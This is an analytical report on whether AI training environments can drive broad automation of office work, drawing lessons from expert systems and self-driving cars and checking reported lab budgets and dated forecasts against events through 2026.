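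If models could safely update their weights at work and share the results, demand for environments that simulate common office work could fall too. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* suggests that this learning would have diminishing returns, with the first 1,000 agents working as consultants each learning a great deal, the next 1,000 less, and the millionth perhaps almost nothing new. But by then a laboratory would have little reason to buy an environment that simulates consulting, because its models would already have learned from the real work.

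Suppliers would be hurt most if models built their own practice environments, even though the models might use more environments than ever. Suppliers could still sell tests, since somebody has to check each new model version before customers get it, but the market for tests is much smaller than the market for training environments.

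## What do expert systems and self-driving cars suggest?

Expert systems and self-driving cars both needed people to deal with very many separate cases. Expert systems, the main commercial AI of the 1980s, stalled largely because people had to write and update the systems' knowledge by hand. Self-driving cars arrived years later than companies promised, but by late 2026 they were carrying passengers in 15 US cities. Reinforcement learning environments need experts in every field, as expert systems did, but a model learns from them, so self-driving cars are the closer comparison.

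### Why were experts the bottleneck?

An expert system applies a specialist's knowledge to a problem, usually in the form of if-then rules. *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) describes how a "knowledge engineer" gets this knowledge into a program. The engineer interviews an expert, writes rules, runs the program on real cases, shows the expert its mistakes and revises the rules. Feigenbaum, whom the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Edward Feigenbaum* (2007) introduces as the father of expert systems, called this process the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. Experts have little time, and they often can't explain how they reach a decision. A doctor may see at a glance that a patient is very ill without being able to list the signs.

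XCON, which the computer maker DEC began using in 1980, shows what rules could achieve and what it took to maintain them. DEC's customers could choose from so many components that most of the computers it sold were one of a kind, so somebody had to check that each order was complete and that the parts fitted together. DEC had tried and failed to automate this check with ordinary programs. A simplified XCON rule might be: if the order includes a disk drive but no controller for it, add a controller.

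*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway et al., 1987) reports that XCON grew to 6,200 rules over seven years and that about half of them changed every year. That is roughly 60 rules a week. XCON still worked well, but it was becoming harder to change, so DEC developed a new programming language and began rewriting the system in it.

XCON was nevertheless a commercial success, reportedly saving DEC tens of millions of dollars a year. Hand-written knowledge can pay for itself when one well-defined task is valuable enough, but people were wrong to expect the same result everywhere. At the height of the boom, *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) compared the "unrealistic expectations" of the time with actual projects and proposed guidelines for choosing suitable applications.

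### What happened to Cyc?

Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to supply the common sense that expert systems lacked. He liked the example of a medical program that might diagnose a rusty car with measles. Cyc's staff wrote down facts that people rarely bother to state, such as that nobody can be in two places at once. Lenat hoped Cyc would eventually have enough knowledge to read ordinary text and learn the rest mostly by itself.

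XCON therefore resembles the coverage argument for environments, since DEC paid for knowledge of one job and got a program that did that job. Cyc resembles the generalization argument, because its builders expected broad ability to appear once it contained enough knowledge.

According to the IT History Society, Lenat estimated in 1986 that Cyc would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years of work. Cycorp, the company that took over the project, later counted over 1,000 person-years and more than 24 million assertions, which include simple facts as well as rules. Cycorp found some paying customers, but Cyc never reached the point of learning mostly by itself. *One Genius' Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016) quotes the computer scientist Pedro Domingos calling Cyc "the most notorious failure in the history of AI". Domingos works on machine learning, the rival approach, but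 few people would call Cyc a success.

Lack of money doesn't explain Cyc's failure very well. At $100 an hour, 1,000 person-years of work cost about $200 million, a fifth of what Anthropic reportedly discussed spending on environments in a single year. A more worrying explanation is that no number of hand-written assertions would have been enough. Cyc's supporters could always say it had too few assertions, just as supporters of environments can always say the existing ones are too few or too crude.

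### Are environments another way of writing rules?

Environments have part of the same bottleneck, since a realistic accounting task still needs an accountant to write it.

However, the accountant only has to describe a good result, whereas a knowledge engineer also needed the method. Somebody reconciling a company's accounts with rules has to write a rule for every common reason why a payment might not match an invoice. A grader can check just the final list of matches, and the model finds its own way to produce it. This helps when experts can recognise good work but can't explain how they do it. It helps much less with writing a tactful letter, because the expert can't fully specify the result either.

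Trained models are also easier to update in one respect, because they can read the latest product catalogue, whereas XCON's rules had to be rewritten whenever DEC's products changed. But training tasks can become outdated too, and laboratories replace many of them when they become too easy for models. If half of the 11 million tasks in the earlier estimate of a frontier training budget had to be replaced every year, the replacements would cost $1.1 billion to $11 billion a year at typical prices. That is probably too pessimistic, because a model trained on an old version of a spreadsheet program would still have most of the skills it needs for the new one.

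In other respects, rules are easier to maintain, because an engineer who finds a bad rule can delete it, although this may affect other rules. Training with a bad grader changes the model's weights, so an engineer can't simply delete the resulting behavior.

The biggest difference between expert systems and models trained in environments is how well their skills transfer to new tasks. XCON's rules about disk controllers were useless for diagnosing an infection, whereas Xi and colleagues' small models improved slightly, on average, in environments they had not practised in. Those gains are far too small to automate the economy cheaply, but Cyc's builders had no comparable evidence that their system was learning to do things they hadn't written down. Expert systems are therefore a good warning that experts may be in short supply, but they don't show much about what models can learn from those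 experts' tasks.

### Which side does "The Bitter Lesson" support?

Rich Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* describes the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own understanding of the problem into their programs, which helped at first. Progress then slowed, and simpler methods that used much more computing power for search or learning overtook the hand-built programs.

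Mechanize's founders cite the essay in favour of environments. Reinforcement learning is a general method, and more computing power lets a model make more attempts and discover strategies nobody gave it. On this reading, environments belong to the kind of AI that won out over systems like XCON and Cyc.

A critic can use the same essay against them, because people still decide which skills a model should practise, then build an imitation Slack and write a grader for each task. That puts human knowledge into the training material instead of the program. Dwarkesh Patel makes essentially this argument when he complains about purpose-built environments for Excel.

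Both readings are partly right, and the balance depends on how builders make the tasks. A task that costs $2,000 to buy uses $2,400 of computing power by Mechanize's estimate, so about 45% of the total pays for building the task, which is mostly people's work. When a model makes a task by planting a bug in existing code for a few cents, nearly all the cost is computing power. Environments will fit Sutton's winning pattern better if models can generate good tasks for most kinds of work, but they will look more like Cyc if every new field needs thousands of expert-written tasks.

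Early gains can't settle the dispute, because Sutton's essay predicts that hand-built knowledge will help at first. A better test would be to hold the amount of human work fixed, increase the computing power, and see whether models keep improving at unfamiliar jobs. Sutton himself prefers agents that keep learning in the real world, which is closer to the critics' position.

### Why did self-driving cars take so long?

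Most driving is routine, but a driver must also handle a huge variety of rare events, such as a mattress on the road or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Engineers call these events the long tail.

Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of rare event, and each kind happens once every 10 million miles on average. A car will meet a rare event about every 10,000 miles, or about once a year for a typical driver. After a million miles of testing, a developer will have seen about 100 such events, of roughly 95 different kinds. The next rare event will still have about a 90% chance of being a kind the developer has never seen.

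Many companies underestimated this problem. Inverse's *Google, Tesla Rack Up the Miles* reported in 2016 that self-driving cars would be ready for the public in four, seven or ten years, depending on who was asked. Ford announced that year that it would have cars without steering wheels in a ride service by 2021. In 2019, Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis by the following year. Neither prediction came true. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding its Cruise robotaxis in 2024.

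Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, kept working on self-driving cars. The ten-year forecast now looks roughly right for people in some large cities, but in 2016 it would have been hard to tell that it was more accurate than the more optimistic forecasts.

### How many miles would show that a car is safe?

Rare events also make safety hard to prove. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If *F* is the chance of a death in any one mile, then:

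chance of no deaths in *n* miles = (1 − *F*)^*n* ≈ e^(−*F* × *n*)

For 95% confidence, a car exactly as dangerous as a human driver must have only a 5% chance of getting this far without a death. Setting the right side to 0.05 gives *F* × *n* = −ln 0.05, or about 3. Therefore:

*n* ≈ 3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive the required distance without a death. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles by the same method. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. By the end of 2015, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles.

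These figures estimate how much driving is needed to prove that a car is safe, not how much is needed to train it. A car could be very safe long before anyone could prove it from mileage. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* objects that the RAND calculation ignores everything known about a car except its mileage. Developers take many precautions before a car goes on the road, so it is more realistic to ask how much driving adds to the confidence they already have.

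Simulation is one source of that earlier confidence. A developer can record a near miss once and replay it thousands of times with a faster cyclist or a wetter road. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver in turn with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But a simulator has the same weakness as an imitation office, because it contains only the situations that somebody recorded or imagined.

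### How safe are Waymo's cars now?

Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, about the distance in the RAND calculation. This doesn't pass the RAND test, which allows no deaths. Other drivers have caused fatal crashes involving Waymo's cars, and the calculation counts every death, whoever was at fault. Waymo considers its mileage too small to compare death rates.

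The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo's cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, while human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had about 58. Waymo's cars also had 82% fewer crashes with any injury. These are the company's own figures, but it reports its crashes to the federal government, publishes the data and uses peer-reviewed methods. The comparison leaves out freeways and includes hardly any snow. The cars also drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

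The results by city are relevant to the question of transfer.

| Area | Driverless miles through June 2026 | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Injury crashes per million miles, human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 |

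Waymo's cars did about as well in Atlanta as in Los Angeles, where they had driven almost eight times as far. What they learned in the first cities evidently carried over to later ones, though Waymo also tests its cars in each new city before offering rides. If every city had needed as much driving as Phoenix, Waymo would have expanded far more slowly.

Waymo provided 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 51,000 a day, although nearly half of the miles were driven without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). The company reportedly plans to grow from about 4,000 cars in October 2026 to 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

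Waymo has done less well on freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three of its cars entered a closed section of Route 101 on November 5, 2026. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on November 11, and the company then paused freeway rides everywhere. It had already paused them in May and filed a recall over more than a dozen similar incidents in closed work zones, so its earlier fix had not worked well enough.

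Waymo issued two more recalls days after the ban, Sinkewicz (2026) reports in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), the recalls covered all 4,488 of its vehicles and concerned closed freeway lanes and cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals.

Self-driving cars have had similar trouble with school buses. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because cars had driven past stopped buses with flashing red lights. No collisions were reported, according to the recall filing. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents happened after the company said its fix was fully in place. The federal road safety agency is now investigating whether the fix worked.

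So a system with an excellent average record can keep failing at particular rare events, including ones its developer has tried to fix. This makes it less likely that a laboratory could find each gap in a model's office skills and fix it by buying a few hundred tasks.

### Is office work easier to automate than driving?

Office mistakes usually do less damage than crashes and are easier to reverse. An employee can correct a bad draft before anyone else reads it, and a company can recover a duplicate payment. Employers can therefore start using a model long before it's as reliable as a robotaxi. Andrej Karpathy, who led computer vision for Tesla's driver-assistance system, has said that each extra nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes about as much work as the one before. Many office tasks need fewer nines than driving does, so making a model reliable enough for them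 should take less work.

Reliability is also much easier to prove when errors are common enough to count. By the RAND calculation's reasoning, a company that wants 95% confidence that a model gets fewer than one invoice in 1,000 wrong needs to see it process about 3,000 in a row correctly. Checking them at five minutes each would take 250 hours and cost $12,500 at $50 an hour. A large company could easily afford this, but a small one might not have 3,000 invoices. Success at one company also would not prove that the model could handle another's procedures.

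Some office errors are as hard to undo as a crash. A model might send a confidential merger plan to a competitor or delete the only copy of a database. To show that the chance of such an error is below one in a million actions, a company would need to observe about three million actions without one.

Waymo's cars can also contact a person for help in unusual situations, so the company didn't have to make them handle every rare situation alone before it removed the driver. An office agent could likewise ask for help when a customer disputes an invoice. If it handled 95% of invoices and passed the rest to an employee, that person could do work that used to take many people, assuming the difficult invoices didn't take much longer than average. But the agent has to recognise when it needs help, rather than confidently handle an unusual dispute in the usual way.

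Office work is harder to automate than driving in one important respect, which is its variety. Driving is one occupation with a few basic actions and similar traffic rules from city to city, while office work includes hundreds of occupations, and many companies have unique procedures. Waymo has spent 17 years on driving alone and still can't offer rides everywhere. Other occupations may not take as long, because developers can work on many office jobs at once and language models start with far more general knowledge than the first self-driving cars had. But the experience with driving suggests that automation will spread unevenly, starting with common tasks whose mistakes are easy to catch, while people keep handling the exceptions for years.

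## What do reported budgets and dated forecasts show so far?

By late 2025, AI laboratories were willing to spend large sums on environments, though small ones compared with their computing budgets. This spending could make sense for a laboratory even if environments never automate most jobs. Few of the dated forecasts can be scored yet. Mechanize's founders probably overestimated how quickly task prices would rise, and Greenblatt's expectation that progress would stay on trend looks too cautious.

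### How much are laboratories spending?

In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. The table lists companies' discussed, contracted, projected and actual spending separately, and includes computing budgets for comparison.

| Amount | What it is for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| More than $1 billion | Anthropic's environments, in the year from September 2025 | Discussed |
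| Hundreds of thousands to several million dollars a quarter | One supplier's contract with a laboratory | Contracted |
| About $19 billion | OpenAI's computing for research and development in 2026 | Projected |
| $50 billion | All of OpenAI's computing in 2026 | Projected |
| $9.9 billion | Anthropic's computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 | Spent |

The first three rows come from Barber and Denain, who learned the contract sizes from interviews. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave the $50 billion figure in testimony, according to Epoch AI. The last row comes from Anthropic's filing. Josh You notes in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent just $433 million on computing in 2023.

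The table has no figure for what a laboratory actually spent on environments. Such costs are hard to find in company accounts. When Epoch AI broke down Anthropic's 2025 spending, it could not even separate out staff costs.

Rough calculations suggest that spending could have been well below $1 billion. Kourabi and Patel thought Anthropic had more than a dozen suppliers. Twelve contracts at $1 million a quarter would cost $48 million a year. To reach $1 billion a year, each of the twelve suppliers would have to receive almost $21 million a quarter, far more than the contracts that Barber and Denain describe. A few very large contracts or spending on Anthropic's own builders could make up the difference.

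The other calculation uses a laboratory's total budget. In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, Greenblatt thought a laboratory might reasonably spend 5% of its budget on environments. Greenblatt put 2025 spending at about $6 billion for Anthropic and $30 billion for OpenAI, which would allow about $300 million and $1.5 billion for environments, respectively. The estimate of Anthropic's spending was probably too low. In December 2025, the company's optimistic projection for the year was a $5.2 billion loss before interest, taxes and depreciation, on revenue of $4.5 billion. That implies costs of about $9.7 billion, 5% of which is $485 million.

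A $1 billion environment budget would have been a major commitment when costs were $9.7 billion. A year later, it would have been only about 2.5% of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure, which is almost $40 billion a year at the third-quarter rate. If environment purchases had grown fourfold along with computing, they would have reached about $4 billion a year, but there is no public evidence that they did.

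Much of this computing power serves customers, so it is fairer to compare the $1 billion with spending on research computing alone. OpenAI's two projections imply that research takes about 38% of its computing budget. If Anthropic's share were similar, $1 billion would be 6% to 7% of its spending on research computing.

Environments may be important even though they take up a small share of the budget. A laboratory can reuse a task in several training runs and generate simple coding tasks for pennies. Laboratories may also be unable to find enough good tasks to buy, since some suppliers struggle to expand without losing quality.

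### What did Google get from Mechanize?

Mechanize raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million, according to Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates*, which dates the announcement to April 24, 2026. The company was then about a year old. The new investors bought less than 2% of it, so the valuation reflects what a few investors paid for a small stake, not what a buyer would pay for the whole company.

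In August, Business Insider reported that Google was discussing a deal with Mechanize worth more than $1.5 billion, three times the April valuation. The staff Google hired would help evaluate and develop its models (Dina, 2026, *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*). Google's licence to the technology would be non-exclusive, so Mechanize could still license it to Google's competitors.

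Sina, again citing Business Insider, reported that the deal was complete by September 12. Mechanize has a new chief executive and expects to continue its other business. The final price is undisclosed. Sina described the terms as public, but the only price in its article is the $1.5 billion from the earlier talks.

The deal is good evidence that Google wanted these people. At typical task prices, $1.5 billion would buy between 750,000 and 7.5 million tasks. If the final price was anywhere near $1.5 billion, Google valued a small team's knowledge of how to make and use good tasks more than a huge stock of ready-made ones. This fits both the interviewees' view that quality control is the bottleneck and the trend towards building environments in-house.

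The deal is much weaker evidence for the founders' larger argument. Sina reports that the recruits mainly work on mid-training, a stage between pre-training and reinforcement learning, and that Google hoped to improve its models at programming, which some of them had done badly. Google also had urgent reasons to pay a high price. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind its original June target, and that Google had lost Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Sina adds that hiring a start-up's team and licensing its technology lets a large company avoid the antitrust review that an ordinary acquisition would face, and Google may have been willing to pay for that too.

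One could even read the price as evidence against the thesis. Mechanize's founding announcement put the world's wages at about $60 trillion a year. A 1% chance of one day earning 1% of that amount for a single year has an expected value of $6 billion, four times the reported price. However, Google did not buy the whole company, and the founders may have thought they could automate more work from inside a lab with far more computing power.

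Like Google, Mercor, one of the large data suppliers, has bought expertise in environments. *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (Riley, 2026) reported the purchase in July. Both deals show that demand for this expertise was strong in mid-2026, but neither buyer has shown that the resulting models can do a wider range of jobs.

### Did tasks become as expensive as Mechanize predicted?

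In August 2025, Erdil and colleagues predicted that tasks would cost a few thousand dollars each within about a year. They based this on the rising cost of training, since a laboratory that uses more computing power on each task wastes more if the task is poor.

The prediction was probably too high for typical tasks. Five months later, Barber and Denain's interviewees still put the usual range at $200 to $2,000. Prices would have had to roughly triple from the middle of that range in seven months to average $3,000 by August 2026. No August prices from the leading American laboratories are public, so a rise that large remains possible.

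Total budgets provide another check. Suppose OpenAI used a quarter of its projected $19 billion of research computing to train models on tasks. If it spent as much on the tasks themselves, as Erdil and colleagues' figures imply, they would cost almost $5 billion, far more than the reported sums for environments. If it spent only a tenth as much on the tasks as on the training, they would cost about $475 million. The quarter is a guess, but equal spending would be plausible only if the true share were very small.

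Erdil and colleagues also expected laboratories to move away from generated tasks, but developers of open-weight models have instead generated tens of thousands of coding tasks automatically. Erdil and colleagues were right that tasks would become longer and more elaborate, though AI pipelines now produce some of the elaborate ones without months of work by experts.

A founder who spoke to Barber and Denain made a more successful prediction, that environments for company workflows would "explode" in 2026. Reflection and Xiaomi both published reports that year describing simulated offices with documents, tools and colleagues. These reports suggest that the founder was right to expect growth, though they don't measure the size of the market.

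### Did better environments push progress above the trend?

In September 2025, Greenblatt thought that better environments had already caused a substantial part of the progress since late 2024. Further improvements would therefore help continue the trend, and progress would slow without them. Greenblatt was responding to people who expected a sudden leap once laboratories obtained good environments.

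The argument applies to AI progress in general. A steady trend can consist of many separate advances that each look huge to the people working on them. When a laboratory moves staff to work on environments, it takes them away from other projects that were probably almost as useful. Greenblatt counted perhaps two advances in about twenty years that clearly broke the trend, namely deep learning at scale, beginning with the image-recognition system AlexNet, and large-scale pre-training, beginning with GPT-1. A breakthrough in environments could be a third, but nothing suggested that it was likely.

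Greenblatt also estimated that, if the trend continued, AI would within three years complete half of well-specified software tasks that take a professional a month. GPT-5's time horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes, and a month of full-time work is about 167 hours, so the forecast required 6.2 doublings, or one about every 177 days. When GPT-6 Astra appeared 13 months later, its reported horizon was about 40 hours. The horizon would have been about 11 hours at the forecast's pace, and about 17 hours at the faster pace Greenblatt had estimated for 2025, one doubling every 135 days.

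Progress therefore seems to have been faster than either version of the trend. Measurements of such long horizons are unreliable, but the gap from the slower version is almost two doublings, which is a lot to explain by measurement error alone.

Greenblatt's forecast about the pace looks wrong, but the claim that environments would not be what broke the trend may still be correct. METR assessed Anthropic and found that AI's contribution to research was probably the main cause of the recent acceleration there. Laboratories also had much more computing power.

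Greenblatt also guessed in a footnote that AI systems would need an 80% chance of completing a task that takes a person 24 hours before they could build good environments mostly by themselves, and expected models to reach that level in about three years. If success falls with task length as in the earlier illustration, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has an 80% chance of completing a 10-hour task. Getting from 10 hours to 24 takes about 1.3 doublings, or less than five months at the latest reported pace. Models could therefore reach the threshold well before 2028, although Greenblatt was very unsure whether it was the right one.

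### Will more reinforcement learning bring smaller returns?

In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, published in October 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that reinforcement learning had almost run out of cheap gains. He used curves published by OpenAI to compare how o1's score on a mathematics competition rose with more reinforcement learning and with more computing power to answer. A hundredfold increase in the computing power for answering raised the score from about 20% to 80%. A hundredfold increase in the computing power for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

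At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through training alone would take a 10,000-fold increase. Ord's rule can be written as:

equivalent increase in computing power for answering ≈ √(increase in reinforcement learning)

Ten times more training is then worth about three times more computing power per answer. This was a bargain while reinforcement learning made up a tiny part of the cost of building a model. If it costs *r* times as much as pre-training, increasing it tenfold multiplies the total cost of training by:

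(1 + 10*r*) ÷ (1 + *r*)

| Reinforcement learning as a share of pre-training cost | Effect of a tenfold increase on total training cost |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times |
| 10% | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 5.5 times |

The benefit is the same in every row. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached the last row by July 2025, and Ord thought the other leading laboratories were probably not far behind. He expected they might get one more jump from another tenfold increase. After that, he thought, progress would depend mainly on letting models think for longer, which costs money with every use.

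The founders' 10,000 years of tasks would supply a training run of about the size at which Ord expected further gains to become expensive. They planned a thousandfold increase over DeepSeek-R1, which by Ord's rule is worth about 32 times more computing power per answer, or roughly 45 percentage points on a test like the mathematics competition. That improvement would be large, but laboratories could not afford another thousandfold increase.

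In its February 2026 reply, Epoch AI agreed that extra computing power often helps more when a model is answering than when it is training, but thought the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure was thin. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, and Ord had to read the slopes from a few points. In another study, scores rose more than twice as steeply with a different training method as with GRPO, though with far less computing power than o1 used. Epoch AI also thought returns had probably improved since o1 and o3, largely because of better and more varied tasks and environments.

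That last point matters most here because Ord's curve shows what happens when a laboratory does more training on mathematics, not when it adds new kinds of work. If variety makes each unit of computing power more useful, the curve is a poor guide to what environments can achieve. However, Epoch AI gave no measurement of how much variety helps, and the published experiments on transfer are too small to provide one.

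Models have improved greatly since Ord wrote, which counts against a simple reading of Ord's argument, that reinforcement learning had few gains left to offer and little else would replace it. But Ord did expect further gains from longer thinking, and some of the most impressive recent results came from very long attempts. Nobody outside the laboratories can tell whether the gains from reinforcement learning were nearly exhausted without knowing how much of it the newer models received.

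### What about 2030 and beyond?

In a December 2025 essay, Dwarkesh Patel expected that by 2030 models would have made significant progress in continual learning and would earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year, but would not have automated all knowledge work. His revenue forecast may come true early. Epoch AI (2026) reports that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, and one more doubling would bring it to more than $200 billion. Growth may not continue at that rate, since Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter.

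The other part of Patel's forecast can't be scored until 2030, but recent evidence fits it. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. *Our latest work* reports that none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. Tasks from one research institute are a narrow sample, but this kind of computer work should be relatively easy to automate.

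*AI Startup Mechanize Aims To Replace All Professional Roles* reports that Mechanize's founders told The New York Times in 2025 that they expected full automation to take 10 to 30 years, which would put it between 2035 and 2055. A failure to replace most office workers by 2030 would therefore not disprove their forecast, and investors could wait decades to find out whether it was right.

| Forecast | Due | Position in December 2026 |
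|---|---|---|
| Laboratories pay a few thousand dollars per task (Erdil and colleagues, August 2025) | About August 2026 | Probably too high |
| Better environments don't push progress above trend (Greenblatt, September 2025) | 2026–2027 | Progress was faster, but the cause is unclear |
| Demand for office environments grows rapidly (a founder, January 2026) | End of 2026 | Probably right |
| AI builds good environments mostly alone (Greenblatt, September 2025) | About 2028 | Could happen sooner |
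| Cheap gains from reinforcement learning end after roughly another tenfold increase (Ord, October 2025) | No date | Needs data that laboratories keep private |
| Revenue reaches hundreds of billions without full automation (Patel, December 2025) | 2030 | Revenue is on course, the rest is too early to score |
| AI automates all work (Mechanize's founders, 2025) | 2035–2055 | Too early to score |

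### Why is spending weak evidence of future automation?

A laboratory can justify buying environments by their effect on its current products. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, or $68 billion a year at that rate. 钛媒体's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026) reports that computing and infrastructure took 58% of the quarter's revenue, which leaves 42 cents of each dollar for everything else. To recover $1 billion spent on environments in a year, the company would need about $2.4 billion in additional revenue, an increase of 3.5%. A modest improvement in its coding models might bring in that much, even if the models never became able to do other jobs.

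Rivalry can also make a purchase worthwhile. If two laboratories buy similar environments, neither may gain customers from the other, but a laboratory that stopped buying could lose many of its own. The companies already pay extra to avoid delays. Anthropic's third-quarter costs included $5 billion for short-term computing commitments, which cost considerably more than multi-year contracts for the same computing power.

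A laboratory may buy more environments because its models generalize poorly, which is how Patel interprets the purchases. But a laboratory that expects broad generalization might buy the same environments for variety, so an outsider can't infer a laboratory's reasons from its spending.

Spending on environments is only weak evidence that they will lead to broad automation if laboratories would have good reasons to buy them either way. Suppose, using invented numbers, that somebody thinks there is a 20% chance that environments will lead to broad automation. They also think laboratories would be 90% likely to spend $1 billion a year on environments in that case, and 70% likely if environments only improved coding products. Learning that the laboratories had spent the money should raise their estimate only to about 24%.

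A fall in spending would be just as hard to interpret. Laboratories might stop buying because the training had failed, or because their models had learned to build the environments themselves.

The number of tasks each new occupation requires would be better evidence of whether training carries over between occupations than the total budget is. If a laboratory needed 5,000 tasks to make a model useful in accounting, then 500 for insurance and 50 for purchasing, the earlier training would probably be carrying over, even if the laboratory kept increasing its budget to enter new fields. If every occupation instead needed another 5,000, the laboratory would have to buy a full set of tasks for each one.
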